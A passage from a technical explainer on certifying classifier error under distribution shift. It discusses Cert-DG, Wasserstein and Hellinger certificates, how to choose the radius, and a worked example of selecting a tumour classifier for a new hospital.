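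$$\phi_\gamma(z_i,y_i)=\sup_z\big\{\ell(Wz+b,\,y_i)-\gamma\lVert z-z_i\rVert^2\big\}.$$

Only one linear layer separates the moved features from the loss, so the search doesn't have to go through the deep network. Cert-DG finds the worst features and the best price $\gamma$ together:

1. It computes the features of every source example and makes a copy that it can move.
2. It moves each copy a small step in the direction that most increases the loss minus the penalty.
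3. It changes $\gamma$ in proportion to the average squared distance moved minus $\rho^2$. The price rises if the copies have moved too far and falls if they have some of the budget left.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 over the data, it returns $\gamma\rho^2$ plus the average of $\phi_\gamma$ at the current positions.

This takes about a minute on a graphics processor for 1,000 examples at one radius. It works with cross-entropy and with a version of the hinge loss, which penalises predictions that are wrong or only narrowly right. For the 0/1 loss, $\phi_\gamma$ has a simple formula, as in the ten-point example.

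### When the search stops too early

As in the method of Sinha and colleagues, step 2 is certain to find the true maximum only if the penalty on distance is high enough, but large radii require a low penalty.

Suppose there is one source example with a single feature. The correct class scores 4 higher than the only other class, and moving the feature by 1 changes this lead by 1. At $\gamma=0.05$, gradient ascent moves the feature by about 0.2 and stops at a peak of height 0.02. A much higher peak, of about 1.0, is at a distance of 10. For a radius of 2, the certificate at this $\gamma$ should be $0.05\times4+1.0=1.20$, but the stopped search gives 0.22. This is below the true worst loss of 0.27, so it is not a valid certificate.

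The algorithm keeps $\gamma$ between two limits that the user chooses. In the example, a lower limit of 0.125 would guarantee that the objective has a single peak and give a valid but loose certificate of 0.52. No lower limit guarantees a single peak for the hinge loss, because an example just on the safe side of the loss's kink can have one peak nearby and another beyond the kink. Mehra and colleagues state, however, that the objective has a single peak for this loss too.

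For the 0/1 loss, the algorithm needs the distance from each example to the nearest misclassified features. Mehra and colleagues looked for these with an attack, which can miss the nearest point and make the certificate too low. With a linear final classifier this is unnecessary, because the distance is exactly

$$\min_{k\ne y}\ \frac{s_y-s_k}{\lVert w_y-w_k\rVert},$$

where $s_k$ is the score of class $k$ and $w_k$ its row of weights.

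Cert-DG's result also doesn't allow for sampling error. The abstract of a 2022 workshop version, *Do Domain Generalization Methods Generalize Well?*, describes the method as a way to evaluate the worst-case loss and doesn't mention certification. That description is safer when the penalty is low.

### A unit of distance that differs between models

Raw distances between features are not comparable across networks. Doubling every feature and halving the final weights changes no prediction, but doubles every distance. Mehra and colleagues therefore moved every source example to its nearest misclassified point and used the Wasserstein distance to the resulting distribution as the unit. If example $i$ has to move by $d_i$, the *normalised distance* of a distribution $Q$ from the source data $P$ is

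$$\frac{W_2(P,Q)}{\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i d_i^2}}.$$

In the ten-point example the unit is $\sqrt{4.8}\approx2.2$. The radius used there, which allowed an error rate of 50%, is about 0.35 units.

At a distance of one unit, the certified accuracy is zero for every model, because the ball then includes the distribution that defines the unit. At a shorter distance of $t$ units, an adversary can move a share $t^2$ of every example's mass to the nearest misclassified point. The certified error is therefore at least $t^2$, which is 25% at half a unit and 64% at 0.8 units.

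So the certified error at a given normalised distance is a poor measure of how far a model's examples are from the boundary. If every example is 1 away from the boundary in one model and 10 away in another, both models have the same certified error, $t^2$, at $t$ units. Certified error is higher only when some examples are much closer to the boundary than others. The second model's larger margins help only if new domains are fewer units away for it than for the first, and checking that requires data from those domains.

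The photos and paintings in the G2DM experiment were 1.2 units away. The certified accuracy at that distance is zero, but the model's measured accuracy was 90% on photos and 75% on paintings. The certificate is valid, since some distribution in the ball makes the model fail completely, but it doesn't indicate how well the model does on either style.

### Why distances between images were worse

Mehra and colleagues also measured distance between images instead of features. They trained WM on digits rotated by 0°, 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°, and it classified digits rotated by 75° with about 95% accuracy. But in pixel space, the 75° digits were about 5 units from the source data, far beyond the distance at which the certificate stops guaranteeing any correct predictions.

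Rotating a digit changes many of its pixels a lot without changing which digit it is, while a small change to well-chosen pixels can make a network fail. The unit of distance is based on those small changes, so an ordinary rotation is a very long distance in pixel space. A trained network can ignore much of the rotation, which brings the rotated digits closer to the originals in representation space.

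Using features also makes the computation easier. The difficult part of the network then affects only the distances, which Cert-DG can compute by passing the images through that part once.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary models had high certified losses even close to the source data, so Mehra and colleagues introduced a training method, DR-DG, to lower them. At the start of each pass through the data, DR-DG finds the nearest misclassified features and sets the radius to a chosen number of units. For each batch, it uses Cert-DG's search to move the features to positions that increase the loss. It then updates the whole network to reduce the loss on the moved features plus the loss of the domain generalisation method it is paired with. With 20 search steps per batch, this added only about 3 seconds to each pass on PACS.

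The experiments tried DR-DG with radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 units on digits and 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on PACS. The table shows two of the four test domains, with DR-DG at its largest radius. For each model, the certified loss is the highest cross-entropy in a ball just large enough to reach the test domain.

| Training | 45° accuracy | 45° loss | 45° certified loss | Art accuracy | Art loss | Art certified loss |
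|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WM | 65.6% | 1.21 | 3.76 | 73.2% | 0.82 | 2.63 |
| WM with DR-DG | 54.5% | 1.41 | 1.77 | 74.2% | 0.88 | 1.53 |
| G2DM | 70.6% | 1.25 | 7.21 | 75.7% | 1.16 | 11.57 |
| G2DM with DR-DG | 60.1% | 1.25 | 2.84 | 70.7% | 1.05 | 8.26 |

Across these two methods, three radii and four test domains (the other two were 30° digits and photos), DR-DG lowered the certified loss in all 24 cases and accuracy in 23. Mehra and colleagues say that it lowered the loss without a significant drop in benchmark performance. That is reasonable for WM on PACS, where accuracy at the largest radius fell by 2 points on photos and rose by 1 on art paintings, but not for the 45° digits, where it fell by about 11 points. They acknowledge a trade-off between worst-case loss and accuracy, and leave ways of reducing it to later work. The results don't include a measure of variation between training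 runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The certified losses before and after DR-DG are also for balls of different sizes. After DR-DG, distorted images were closer to the source data, so a smaller ball reached them. The smaller ball does not fully explain the lower certified loss, because the worst loss also fell at most of the fixed normalised distances.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from training on features that no longer fit their labels. At a radius of one unit or more, the allowed change is large enough to move every example across the decision boundary, but the training label stays the same. The features of a handwritten 3 can become those of an ordinary 8 while the network is still trained to label them as a 3. *Cross Contrasting Feature Perturbation for Domain Generalization* (2023) similarly criticises earlier worst-case training, arguing that changing the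 last layer's features destroys the information that distinguishes the classes. It changes features in earlier layers instead.

Researchers still use this kind of worst-case training. The 2025 method of Cheng and colleagues includes training against the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball. They prove that, for a suitable penalty, the distribution the method finds is the worst of all those at most as far from the starting distribution.

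### What does a certified loss of 11.57 mean?

A model that ignores the image and gives each of the seven PACS classes a probability of 1/7 has a cross-entropy of $\ln7\approx1.95$ on every distribution, so its certified loss is also 1.95 at any radius. On art paintings, WM and G2DM both did worse than this, with certified losses of 2.63 and 11.57. With DR-DG, WM's certified loss was 1.53, which is better than uniform guessing, but G2DM's was still far above 1.95.

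None of the certified losses guarantees any level of accuracy, because they are all above $\ln2\approx0.69$, the smallest cross-entropy that a wrong answer can have. The lowest value Mehra and colleagues report for any of these test domains is 0.80, for WM with DR-DG on 30° digits. Dividing it by $\ln2$ gives an upper bound of 115% on the error rate, although the model's measured accuracy was 88%.

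Cross-entropy can also rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. Suppose one model always gives the correct PACS class a probability of 15% and each of the others slightly less. It classifies every image correctly, with a cross-entropy of 1.90. A second model that always gives the correct class 49% and one wrong class 51% misclassifies every image, yet its cross-entropy is only 0.71.

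Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, proved that at every positive radius, for some data, the worst-case cross-entropy is lower for a model whose worst-case error is close to 100% than for one whose worst-case error is zero. Only the 0/1 loss and simple rescalings of it always rank models correctly by worst-case error. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that worst-case cross-entropy and worst-case error ranked in opposite orders, though they estimated both with attacks, which give only lower bounds.

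A model's confidence alone can change its certified loss. In the earlier example with a lead of 4, the decision boundary is 4 away, so one unit of normalised distance is 4. The certified cross-entropy at one unit is about 1.0. Doubling the final layer's weights raises the lead to 8 without changing any prediction or normalised distance. The source loss falls from 0.018 to 0.0003, but the certified loss at one unit doubles to 2.0.

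On art paintings, G2DM was 2.4 points more accurate than WM, but its certified loss was more than four times as high. More extreme scores may explain part of that difference, as less extreme ones may explain part of DR-DG's improvement. Mehra and colleagues do not separate out the effect of the scores. One could do so by rescaling each model's scores before certification to give equally reliable probabilities on held-back source data, or by using the 0/1 loss. They demonstrate the 0/1 loss on a WM model trained on digits but compare the methods using cross-entropy.

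### Does WM's lower certified loss show that it generalises better?

WM had lower certified losses than the other three methods. Mehra and colleagues say this is because WM reduces the Wasserstein distance between source domains during training, and the certificate also measures Wasserstein distance. G2DM and CDAN align the domains with discriminators instead, and VREX doesn't explicitly align them.

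This advantage matters little, because the experiment with equal distances showed that Wasserstein distance in representation space is a poor guide to which shifts cause errors. G2DM was also more accurate than WM on three of the four test domains, and WM was ahead only on photos, by about 2 points. Four domains are too few to show that G2DM generalises better, but they give no reason to prefer WM either. Mehra and colleagues say it remains an open question which method works best overall.

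They take the large gap between certified and measured losses as evidence that the models would do much worse on some other distributions. This is true in representation space if the search worked. Part of the gap arises because the attacks they used for comparison applied the same distance limit to every image. Le and colleagues measured this effect on a CIFAR-10 network that classified 84.6% of unaltered images correctly. Accuracy fell to 55.5% under attacks that kept every image within a small radius, and to 25.2% when the same radius limited only the root-mean-square distance across images.

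### Features that no image produces

A ball in representation space can contain features that no image would produce. For example, if the last hidden layer uses ReLUs, its features are never negative, but the search can make them negative. The certificate still covers every real domain whose features lie in the ball, but the worst case the search finds may be one that no real images could produce.

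Mehra and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible disadvantage. They argue that restricting the search to features of actual images would take much more computation, since every step would have to go through the whole network, and would make little difference. They ran the restricted search for WM and G2DM on Rotated MNIST, still measuring distance between features. The worst losses were very similar to those from the unrestricted search, and closer still after training with DR-DG.

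This is good evidence that, for these networks, altered images can produce most of the damaging features. If the restricted search missed the worst images, its losses were too low and the true gap is even smaller. But the search could choose any pattern of pixels, including digits covered in carefully designed noise, so the comparison doesn't show that a scanner, a camera or an artist would ever produce such images. It also used only a small network and digits, and the result may not hold for a large network trained on cartoons and sketches.

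### What later work found

Two of the original researchers later used the distance itself to predict accuracy. *Test-time Assessment of a Model's Performance on Unseen Domains via Optimal Transport* (Mehra, Zhang and Hamm, 2024) compared the features of labelled source images with those of unlabelled images from a new domain, using the model's own predictions in place of the missing labels. It tested the distance on PACS and VLCS, and on copies of the images with 12 kinds of distortion at five levels of severity. The correlation between the distance and a given model's accuracy averaged −0.86, compared with −0.36 for a common alternative, the average uncertainty of the model's predictions.

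This is consistent with the earlier finding that accuracy varies at a fixed distance, because a correlation of −0.86 leaves about a quarter of the variance in accuracy unexplained. If a model's accuracy across domains has a standard deviation of 15 points, predictions from distance would typically be off by about 8 points. Heavier distortion both increases the distance and lowers accuracy, so a wide range of severities makes a strong correlation more likely.

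Distance was much less useful for choosing between networks than for choosing the source data. Across eight architectures compared on the same new domain, the correlation averaged −0.51, compared with −0.93 for choosing the source data. However, each source-data comparison involved only a handful of options, such as training on cartoons, on photos, on sketches or on all three.

*Certifiable Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) also certifies in a space of meaningful features, but it certifies the prediction for each input separately instead of the average loss over a distribution.

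*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) replaces the ball with assumptions about what causes what. It starts from a causal diagram that shows how variables influence each other and marks the parts that may differ in the new domain. It then looks for the highest error a model could have in any domain consistent with both the diagram and the source data.

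On ColoredMNIST, the diagram used for certification allows the link between colour and label to change but keeps everything else fixed. For models trained on the standard 90% and 80% domains, the worst-case error was about 95% for ERM, 90% for GroupDRO and 65% for IRM, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier trained on greyscale versions of the images had a worst-case error of 25%. Models that relied more on colour had higher worst-case errors, and a certificate based only on source error cannot detect this reliance.

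The method needs a correct diagram. For example, if the way people write digits also changes, a worst-case estimate that allows only colour to change may be too low. The proof also assumes unlimited source data. In practice, the method trains neural networks to generate possible new domains and searches among them for the worst, so it can also miss the worst case if the search fails.

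## How large must the ball be, and is the next domain in it?

A certificate bounds the loss only in domains inside its ball, so someone has to choose a radius large enough to include the next domain. The certified loss depends heavily on that choice. For a model with a source error of 10%, the Hellinger bound rises from 20% at a radius of 0.1 to 46% at 0.3. A hospital that cannot tell which of these radii applies does not know which error rate to plan for.

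### Sampling error and a change of domain

A radius can allow for two different things. Let $\hat P_n$ be the distribution of $n$ source examples, $P$ the distribution they came from, and $Q$ the next domain. By the triangle inequality,

$$W(\hat P_n,Q)\ \le\ W(\hat P_n,P)+W(P,Q).$$

The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as $n$ grows. The second is the change of domain, which no amount of source data reduces. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*. A radius meant to prevent overfitting should shrink to zero as data accumulate, while one meant for a shift depends on how much risk the user will accept. They note that choosing a radius for a shift is not purely a statistical problem.

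Statistical rules for the radius account only for sampling error. The most direct rule makes the ball around the sample large enough to contain $P$ with high probability. Unless the dimension $d$ is very small, the typical Wasserstein distance between the sample and $P$ shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$. Halving it takes $2^d$ times as many examples, which is 1,024 times in ten dimensions and about $10^{925}$ times for the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image. Real images vary in far fewer independent ways, so the true rate is better, but these balls are often still too large to be useful.

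Frogner, Claici and colleagues (2019) measured how large the ball must be in *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally-Robust Learning*. They trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, against the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball, using the smallest radius at which the ball contained the full dataset. With up to 1,000 labelled examples, the guarantee was vacuous on all but one of their datasets. The trained classifiers gave both classes a probability of one half, whatever the input. None of these experiments involved a change of domain.

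Users of DRO therefore tend to choose the radius by cross-validation, which favours much smaller balls. In one example with 20 labelled cases from a breast-cancer dataset, Frogner and colleagues found that the best-performing radius was about 1% of the distance to the test data. Such a radius can improve accuracy, but the ball doesn't even contain the source distribution, so the worst loss inside it doesn't certify the model for real use. Blanchet and colleagues describe another rule, which takes the smallest ball containing at least one distribution with the same best model as $P$. That radius shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ in any fixed dimension, but the rule is designed to estimate the best model well, and its ball may also exclude $P$.

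For an already trained model, the radius doesn't need to cover sampling error. As shown earlier, with 10,000 held-out examples, sampling error adds only 1.2 percentage points to a Wasserstein certificate for a loss between 0 and 1, whatever the dimension. The whole radius can then cover the change of domain, which the statistical rules don't address.

More data may also fail to shrink the radius if the ball has the wrong centre. Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, consider balls centred on a forecasting model's predicted distribution. If the model has the wrong form, such as a bell curve for outcomes with a long tail, then even the best-fitting bell curve is some distance $\Delta$ from the true distribution. Any valid radius must then be at least $\Delta$, however much data there is. They use held-out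 data to correct the centre and the transport cost.

### Calibrating the radius on past data

Another approach is to choose the radius that would have worked in the past. Zhou and colleagues did this for power cuts in Indianapolis, where an electricity company must decide in advance how many resources to buy. Each month, they scaled the radius, aiming for 90% coverage over the preceding 12 months. The method needs no theory of how power cuts change, but it assumes that next month will resemble the last twelve. If a new kind of storm arrives, the radius adjusts only afterwards.

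*Conformal prediction* makes the assumption behind such calibration explicit. It scores each past case, for example by the size of the model's error, and sets a threshold that the next score will stay below with a chosen probability. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that conformal prediction and Wasserstein DRO correct the same estimate in two ways. To find a threshold for 90% of scores, conformal prediction takes a percentile of the past scores slightly above the 90th, while DRO takes the 90th percentile and adds a margin based on the radius. If the next case may come from a different distribution, both methods in the paper's formulation require a known limit on its distance from the past cases, so conformal prediction still requires choosing a radius for a change of domain.

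Distances to past domains can be used to set the radius. Suppose we measure the distance from a fixed source distribution to each of $n$ further domains, drawn independently from the same population as the next one. By the ranking argument used earlier for error rates, the next domain is no further from the source than the furthest of these with probability at least $n/(n+1)$. A ball whose radius is the largest observed distance therefore contains the next domain with probability at least 75% for three domains and at least 95% for 19.

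If those $n$ domains have labels, however, this certificate is never better than testing the model directly in each of them. All $n$ domains are in the ball, so the certified loss is at least as high as the model's largest loss in any of them. That largest loss also bounds the loss in the next domain with the same probability, $n/(n+1)$, and measuring it requires no distance, duality or access to the network. A certificate adds information only if the radius comes from another source, such as a manufacturer's tolerance for the colour of a stain, or if the $n$ domains have no labels.

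### Distances between observed domains

*Individual fairness* requires a model to treat similar people similarly. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023) certifies this over a Wasserstein ball by bounding how much a model's output can differ between similar people, on average over a population. One of its experiments uses Folktables, a collection of US census data with tasks such as predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. The model trained only on data from California but had to be fair in other states. The researchers set the radius to the upper quartile of the Wasserstein distances between pairs of states.

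This is a sensible way to get a radius of a realistic size, but by construction a quarter of the observed pairs are further apart than the radius. The number of pairs also exaggerates the evidence, because all 1,225 pairs come from only 50 states. California appears in 49 of those pairs, or 4%, so every other state could lie outside a ball around California even though three quarters of all pairs are closer together than its radius. The largest distance from California to any other state would be a safer choice. The radius also depends on what kind of difference people have recorded, and in this study data from different years were closer together than data from different states.

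A benchmark such as PACS has only three source domains once one is held out, so it provides three distances, which are too few to infer much about the next domain.

Even the source domains can be far from the centre of the ball. Suppose a Hellinger ball is centred on the pooled data from three equally large source domains that share no inputs, such as paintings, cartoons and photos. The affinity between the pool and each domain is $\sqrt{1/3}\approx0.58$, so each is at a distance of 0.65. For a model with a pooled error of 10%, the certificate at that radius is an upper bound of 92% on the error, which is almost no guarantee. Yet the model's error in a source domain cannot exceed 30%, since each domain is a third of the pool. A ball with a smaller radius would exclude the source domains, so it would be hard to defend as a description of plausible new ones.

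### Measuring the distance to a new domain

A hospital about to adopt a model may have thousands of its own images, though few or no labels. It could try to measure the distance between those images and the source data instead of guessing a radius.

Sampling error also distorts estimates of the Wasserstein distance. If two samples of 1,000 points come from the same distribution, with 100 independent features that each follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the true distance is zero. But the measured distance is at least about 11, because that is roughly how far each point in one sample is from its nearest neighbour in the other. By comparison, shifting every feature by half a standard deviation gives a true distance of only 5. The measured squared distance is too large on average, so using it is cautious, but a radius of 11 would make most certificates useless. Subtracting the distance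 between two samples from the same hospital would give a rough estimate, but not a proven upper limit.

The Hellinger distance is no easier. Weber and colleagues call its estimation from samples "largely an open problem". Comparing two collections of images directly doesn't help, because they usually have no image in common and so appear to be at the maximum distance of 1. A classifier trained to tell the domains apart does give some information. If it names the correct domain with accuracy $A$ on equal numbers of new images from each, then

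$$H(P,Q)\ \ge\ \sqrt{1-\sqrt{1-(2A-1)^2}}.$$

If a classifier tells the domains apart with 95% accuracy, the distance between them is at least 0.75, and the certified error of a model with a source error of 10% is at least 98%. Classifiers identified the medical centre about that accurately from the features of most of the pathology models described earlier. Even 60% accuracy implies a distance of at least 0.14 and a certified error of at least 25%. Chance-level accuracy does not prove that the hospital is in the ball, because a better classifier might still separate the domains.

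Distances between learned features are often more relevant than distances between images, as the rotated digits showed, but they depend on the network that computes the features. Retraining the network changes a hospital's distance, so no single list of distances between hospitals can be used with every model.

Learned features can also hide the shift that matters. In the earlier example with shape and colour, suppose that half the images in every domain are red and half are green, and that a network's features record only colour. The source domain and the domain where the link between colour and label reverses then have the same distribution of features. The distance measured without labels is therefore zero, although the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 10%. The features omit the object's shape, which could have revealed the change.

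### Shifts that a distance leaves out

Most Wasserstein certificates for classifiers do not let mass move between labels, which amounts to treating different labels as infinitely far apart. If tumour patches make up 50% of the source data and 51% of a new hospital's data, the new hospital is therefore at infinite distance, even if its slides look exactly the same. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), which audits models for fairness between groups, uses a similar ball. It averages distance over every combination of group and label, weighted by the original proportions, so the ball cannot contain a population with a different mix of groups.

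Giving label changes a finite cost can also make the certificate too loose. If changing a label costs $c$, going from 50% tumour patches to 80% requires $\rho^2$ to be at least $0.3c$, because at least 30% of the data must change label. But within the same radius, an adversary could instead relabel 30% of the data that the model gets right, without moving any images. If the source error is 10%, the certificate is then at least 40%, whereas a change in class proportions alone can raise the error to at most 16%, as calculated earlier.

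A better solution is to certify each class separately. If $C_k$ is a certificate for the error within class $k$, the error at a hospital with class proportions $q_k$ is at most $\sum_k q_kC_k$. This bound covers any change in the proportions, as well as movement of the images within each class. The method requires enough examples of every class and a radius for each.

Conditional shift is harder to deal with because unlabelled data cannot reveal it. Weber and colleagues point out that under covariate shift, where the relation between input and label stays the same, the Hellinger distance depends only on the inputs, so it could in principle be estimated from unlabelled data. Suppose instead that a new hospital's images match the source images exactly, but its pathologists give the opposite label to a tenth of them. The distance between the images is zero, which would suggest that the model's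 error is still 10%. But the distance between the joint distributions of images and labels is $\sqrt{0.1}\approx0.32$, and the error can be as high as 20%.

Unlabelled data can still make a ball smaller. Frogner and colleagues kept only the distributions in the ball whose inputs matched a set of unlabelled examples and whose class proportions lay in a plausible range. On every dataset, this gave a non-vacuous bound at sample sizes where the ordinary ball gave none. Their unlabelled examples came from the same distribution as the labelled ones. With unlabelled images from a new hospital, the same restriction would fix the distribution of inputs, but the radius would still have to limit how the hospital's labels differ, and confirming that it does would require labels.

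### Naming the shifts in advance

A general ball includes many irrelevant distributions, so several researchers have replaced it with a set of shifts that the user specifies. In the earlier income-prediction experiment, for example, only the class proportions could change.

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the user sort the variables into three groups. The distribution of the variables $Z$ stays fixed, the variables $W$ may change in how they depend on $Z$, and everything else follows from $Z$ and $W$ as before. In a hospital, $Z$ could be a patient's age and history and $W$ whether a doctor orders a blood test. The user also chooses a share $s$. The method looks for the part of the data, containing a share $s$ of the patients at every value of $Z$, on which the model's average loss is highest:

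$$\sup_{h}\ \frac1s\,\mathbb E\big[h(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)\big]\qquad\text{with}\quad \mathbb E\big[h(W,Z)\mid Z\big]=s.$$

Here $\mu(W,Z)$ is the expected loss for patients with given values of $W$ and $Z$, and $h$ is the fraction of these patients that the method selects. Among patients with the same $Z$, no value of $W$ can become more than $1/s$ times as common as before.

For example, suppose half the patients are old, doctors test half of each age group, and $s=0.5$. The model's error is 5% for tested young patients, 10% for untested young patients, 20% for tested old patients and 40% for untested old patients. If both age and test orders can change, the worst half is all the old patients, and the error is 30%. If only test orders can change, the worst half is the untested patients of both ages, and the error is 25%. Subbaswamy and colleagues saw the same effect with a real diagnostic model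 and $s=0.6$. The worst case under covariate shift had a very different age distribution from the real patients, while the worst change in test orders left the age distribution the same.

The answer is a statistical estimate, because $\mu$ must be estimated from data. Subbaswamy and colleagues fit $\mu$ with machine learning on part of the data and correct it on the rest. Under certain conditions, the error of the final estimate then shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, even when the fitted $\mu$ converges more slowly.

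Choosing $s$ can be as difficult as choosing a radius. In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) give an example where the worst 20% corresponds to a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. This can happen whenever doctors test at least 20% of healthy patients and leave at least 20% of sick patients untested. They instead describe the shift with a few adjustable numbers. If $\eta$ is the log-odds that a doctor orders a test for a given kind of patient, the shift changes it to $\eta+\delta_1$ for sick patients and $\eta+\delta_0$ for healthy ones. The user limits the size of $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$.

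Suppose that half the patients are sick, and that doctors test 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. The model's error is 5% for tested sick patients, 40% for untested sick patients, 30% for tested healthy patients and 5% for untested healthy patients. If the log-odds of being tested can change by at most 1 in each group, doctors could test as few as about 60% of the sick and as many as about 40% of the healthy. The table compares this set of shifts with two broader sets.

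| Set of shifts | Worst error |
|---|---|
| No shift | 11% |
| Log-odds of testing change by at most 1 | 17% |
| Hellinger ball of radius 0.16, just large enough to contain the 17% case | 29% |
| Worst 20% of the sick and worst 20% of the healthy | 35% |

A doctor can judge whether a fall in testing from 80% to 60% is plausible much more easily than whether a Hellinger distance of 0.16 is. Thams and colleagues approximate the loss by a quadratic function of numbers like the testing rate, so that they can find the worst case quickly even when there are many of them. In classifying gender from images, this method found shifts that were more damaging than those found by direct reweighting, took far less time, and predicted the resulting accuracy more reliably. The approximation is not itself an upper bound on the loss, so a certificate would have to add the bound they give on its error.

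The transport cost can also include outside knowledge. Blanchet and colleagues describe a method for choosing investments that uses option prices to estimate which returns investors expect to be volatile. This cost is lower for changes to past returns with high expected volatility, so the adversary concentrates on changes that investors consider likely.

A guarantee for a narrower set covers only the shifts in that set. For example, a guarantee against changes in test ordering does not cover a new hospital's use of a different laboratory. Both methods for clinical data also reweight patients already in the source data. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that data from an emergency department cannot reliably show how a model will perform in intensive care, where events occur that never happen in an emergency department. For the same reason, neither method could estimate a model's performance on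 sketches using only paintings, cartoons and photos.

It therefore makes sense to study how real domains differ before choosing which shifts to certify against. With labelled slides from two hospitals, researchers can check whether the class proportions, the staining or the labelling of borderline tissue changed. If the labelling changed most, a certificate against new stains would miss the main difference between the hospitals. But this comparison needs labelled data from several domains, and a few domains may not show the kind of change that occurs in the next one.

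### Certifying against future regimes

Even when the user names the right kind of shift, its size can remain unknown. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, studies a simple case in which every day is either calm or a crisis, as in financial markets. If a share $\pi$ of the training days are crises and a share $\pi'$ of future days will be, the average error changes by exactly

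$$(\pi'-\pi)\,(R_{\text{crisis}}-R_{\text{calm}}).$$

A model might have an error of 10% on calm days and 40% on crisis days. If 5% of the training days were crises, its average error was 11.5%. If 30% of future days are crises, its average error will be 19%. A certificate that has to hold for every possible share of crises cannot be lower than 40%, even though both error rates are known exactly. Limiting the share to 30% lowers the certificate to 19%, but then someone has to justify the limit.

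Poudel states a general version of this penalty. Any certificate valid for every future mix of regimes must exceed the training error by at least the mismatch in the mix times a measure of how different the regimes are, apart from allowances for sampling. As printed, this cannot hold for every model, because a model with the same error in both regimes has that error whatever the mix. It makes sense as a statement about the worst model in a class. Poudel also considers training data that contain no crises. A learner cannot infer from such data what a crisis will look like, however many calm days they include.

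Poudel tested the penalty on 25 years of data from ten stock indices. Its correlation with the change in error was 0.729 when it was calculated with the share of crisis days that actually followed, but 0.084, which is indistinguishable from zero, when it was calculated from the training period alone. The high correlation is partly built in, because the penalty and the change in error both contain the factor $\pi'-\pi$. The low correlation may be partly due to Poudel's forecast, the probability that a calm day precedes a crisis day, which is a poor guide to the share of crisis days over the following two years. For example, if crises begin after 1% of calm days and last 50 days on average, they take up a third of all days in the long run. A better forecast might raise the correlation, but a certificate would still depend on the forecast being right.

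## What can a practitioner do with a certificate?

Suppose a team has two certified tumour classifiers, A and B. A new hospital wants to use one of them but will not accept an error rate above 20%. At first the team has no data from the hospital. Later it receives unlabelled images, and finally a small labelled sample. The team, the hospital and their numbers are invented, but the studies the team draws on are real.

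### Choosing between the models

A has a source error of 5% and B has one of 8%. However, A's correctly classified images all lie 1 unit from the decision boundary, while B's all lie 2 units away, with the same distance between images used for both. An adversary in a $W_2$ ball of radius $\rho$ has a budget of $\rho^2$. Moving a share $s$ of the images to the boundary costs $s$ for A and $4s$ for B, so at small radii the worst error rates are

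$$0.05+\rho^2\ \text{ for A}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.08+\frac{\rho^2}{4}\ \text{ for B}.$$

The curves cross at a radius of 0.2, and beyond it B has the better guarantee. The team can also find the radius at which each model's guarantee no longer meets the hospital's limit. For a Hellinger certificate with source error $\varepsilon$ and limit $L$, the earlier formula for the bound gives this radius as

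$$\rho^*=\sqrt{1-\cos\!\big(\arcsin\sqrt{L}-\arcsin\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)}.$$

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 5% | 8% |
| Worst error at Wasserstein radius 0.5 | 30% | 14% |
| Wasserstein radius where the 20% guarantee ends | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Hellinger radius where the 20% guarantee ends | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The two distances rank the models in opposite orders, and both rankings are correct. A is safer if the new hospital mostly has a different mix of familiar images, and B is safer if all its images look slightly different. The team expects a new stain, so it chooses B.

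Radii for different distances measure different things, so B's 0.69 is not a stronger guarantee than A's 0.17. Even two Wasserstein radii may not be comparable, because storing pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 multiplies every radius by 255 without changing the model.

In this example the Wasserstein curves are exact. With real networks they are usually upper bounds, so one model's curve may be lower only because its bound is tighter. To show that A is more fragile than B at some radius, a practitioner has to attack A and find a distribution in the ball on which A's error exceeds B's certified bound.

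Certificates can also show that a model is fragile to small shifts from the source data. Suppose two batches of slides from the same source hospital are 0.3 apart. A's worst error at that radius is 14%, so a shift no larger than the ordinary difference between batches could almost triple its source error. That is worth investigating even if A is never used at a new hospital. In a real model, some images are closer to the boundary than others. The team could look at which ones the adversary moves first and collect more like them.

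### Before any data arrive

With B's certificate, the team can tell the hospital: "If your share of tumour patches matches our source data, and your images are within Wasserstein distance 0.69 of ours, the error rate will be at most 20%." A real certificate would add a confidence level to allow for sampling error. The team must include the condition about tumour patches because this kind of ball excludes any change in class proportions.

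The team cannot drop the conditions and promise an error rate below 20%, because it has no evidence that the hospital is in the ball. It also cannot say that B would meet the limit at 95% of hospitals without testing B at a sample of them.

The bound is also an upper limit on the error, not a forecast of it. Inside the ball, B's error could be 8%, or 3% at a hospital with unusually clear slides. In the earlier label-shift example, the certificate was 36%, but the change in class proportions could raise the error to at most 16%, so a hospital that hired enough staff to correct errors in 36% of patches would have hired far too many.

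If the ball has to be so large that the certified error is 100%, the bound is vacuous and the hospital has learned nothing about B. A vacuous bound is no better a reason to reject a model than to accept it. One of the PACS models described earlier was 90% accurate on photos at a distance where its certified accuracy was zero.

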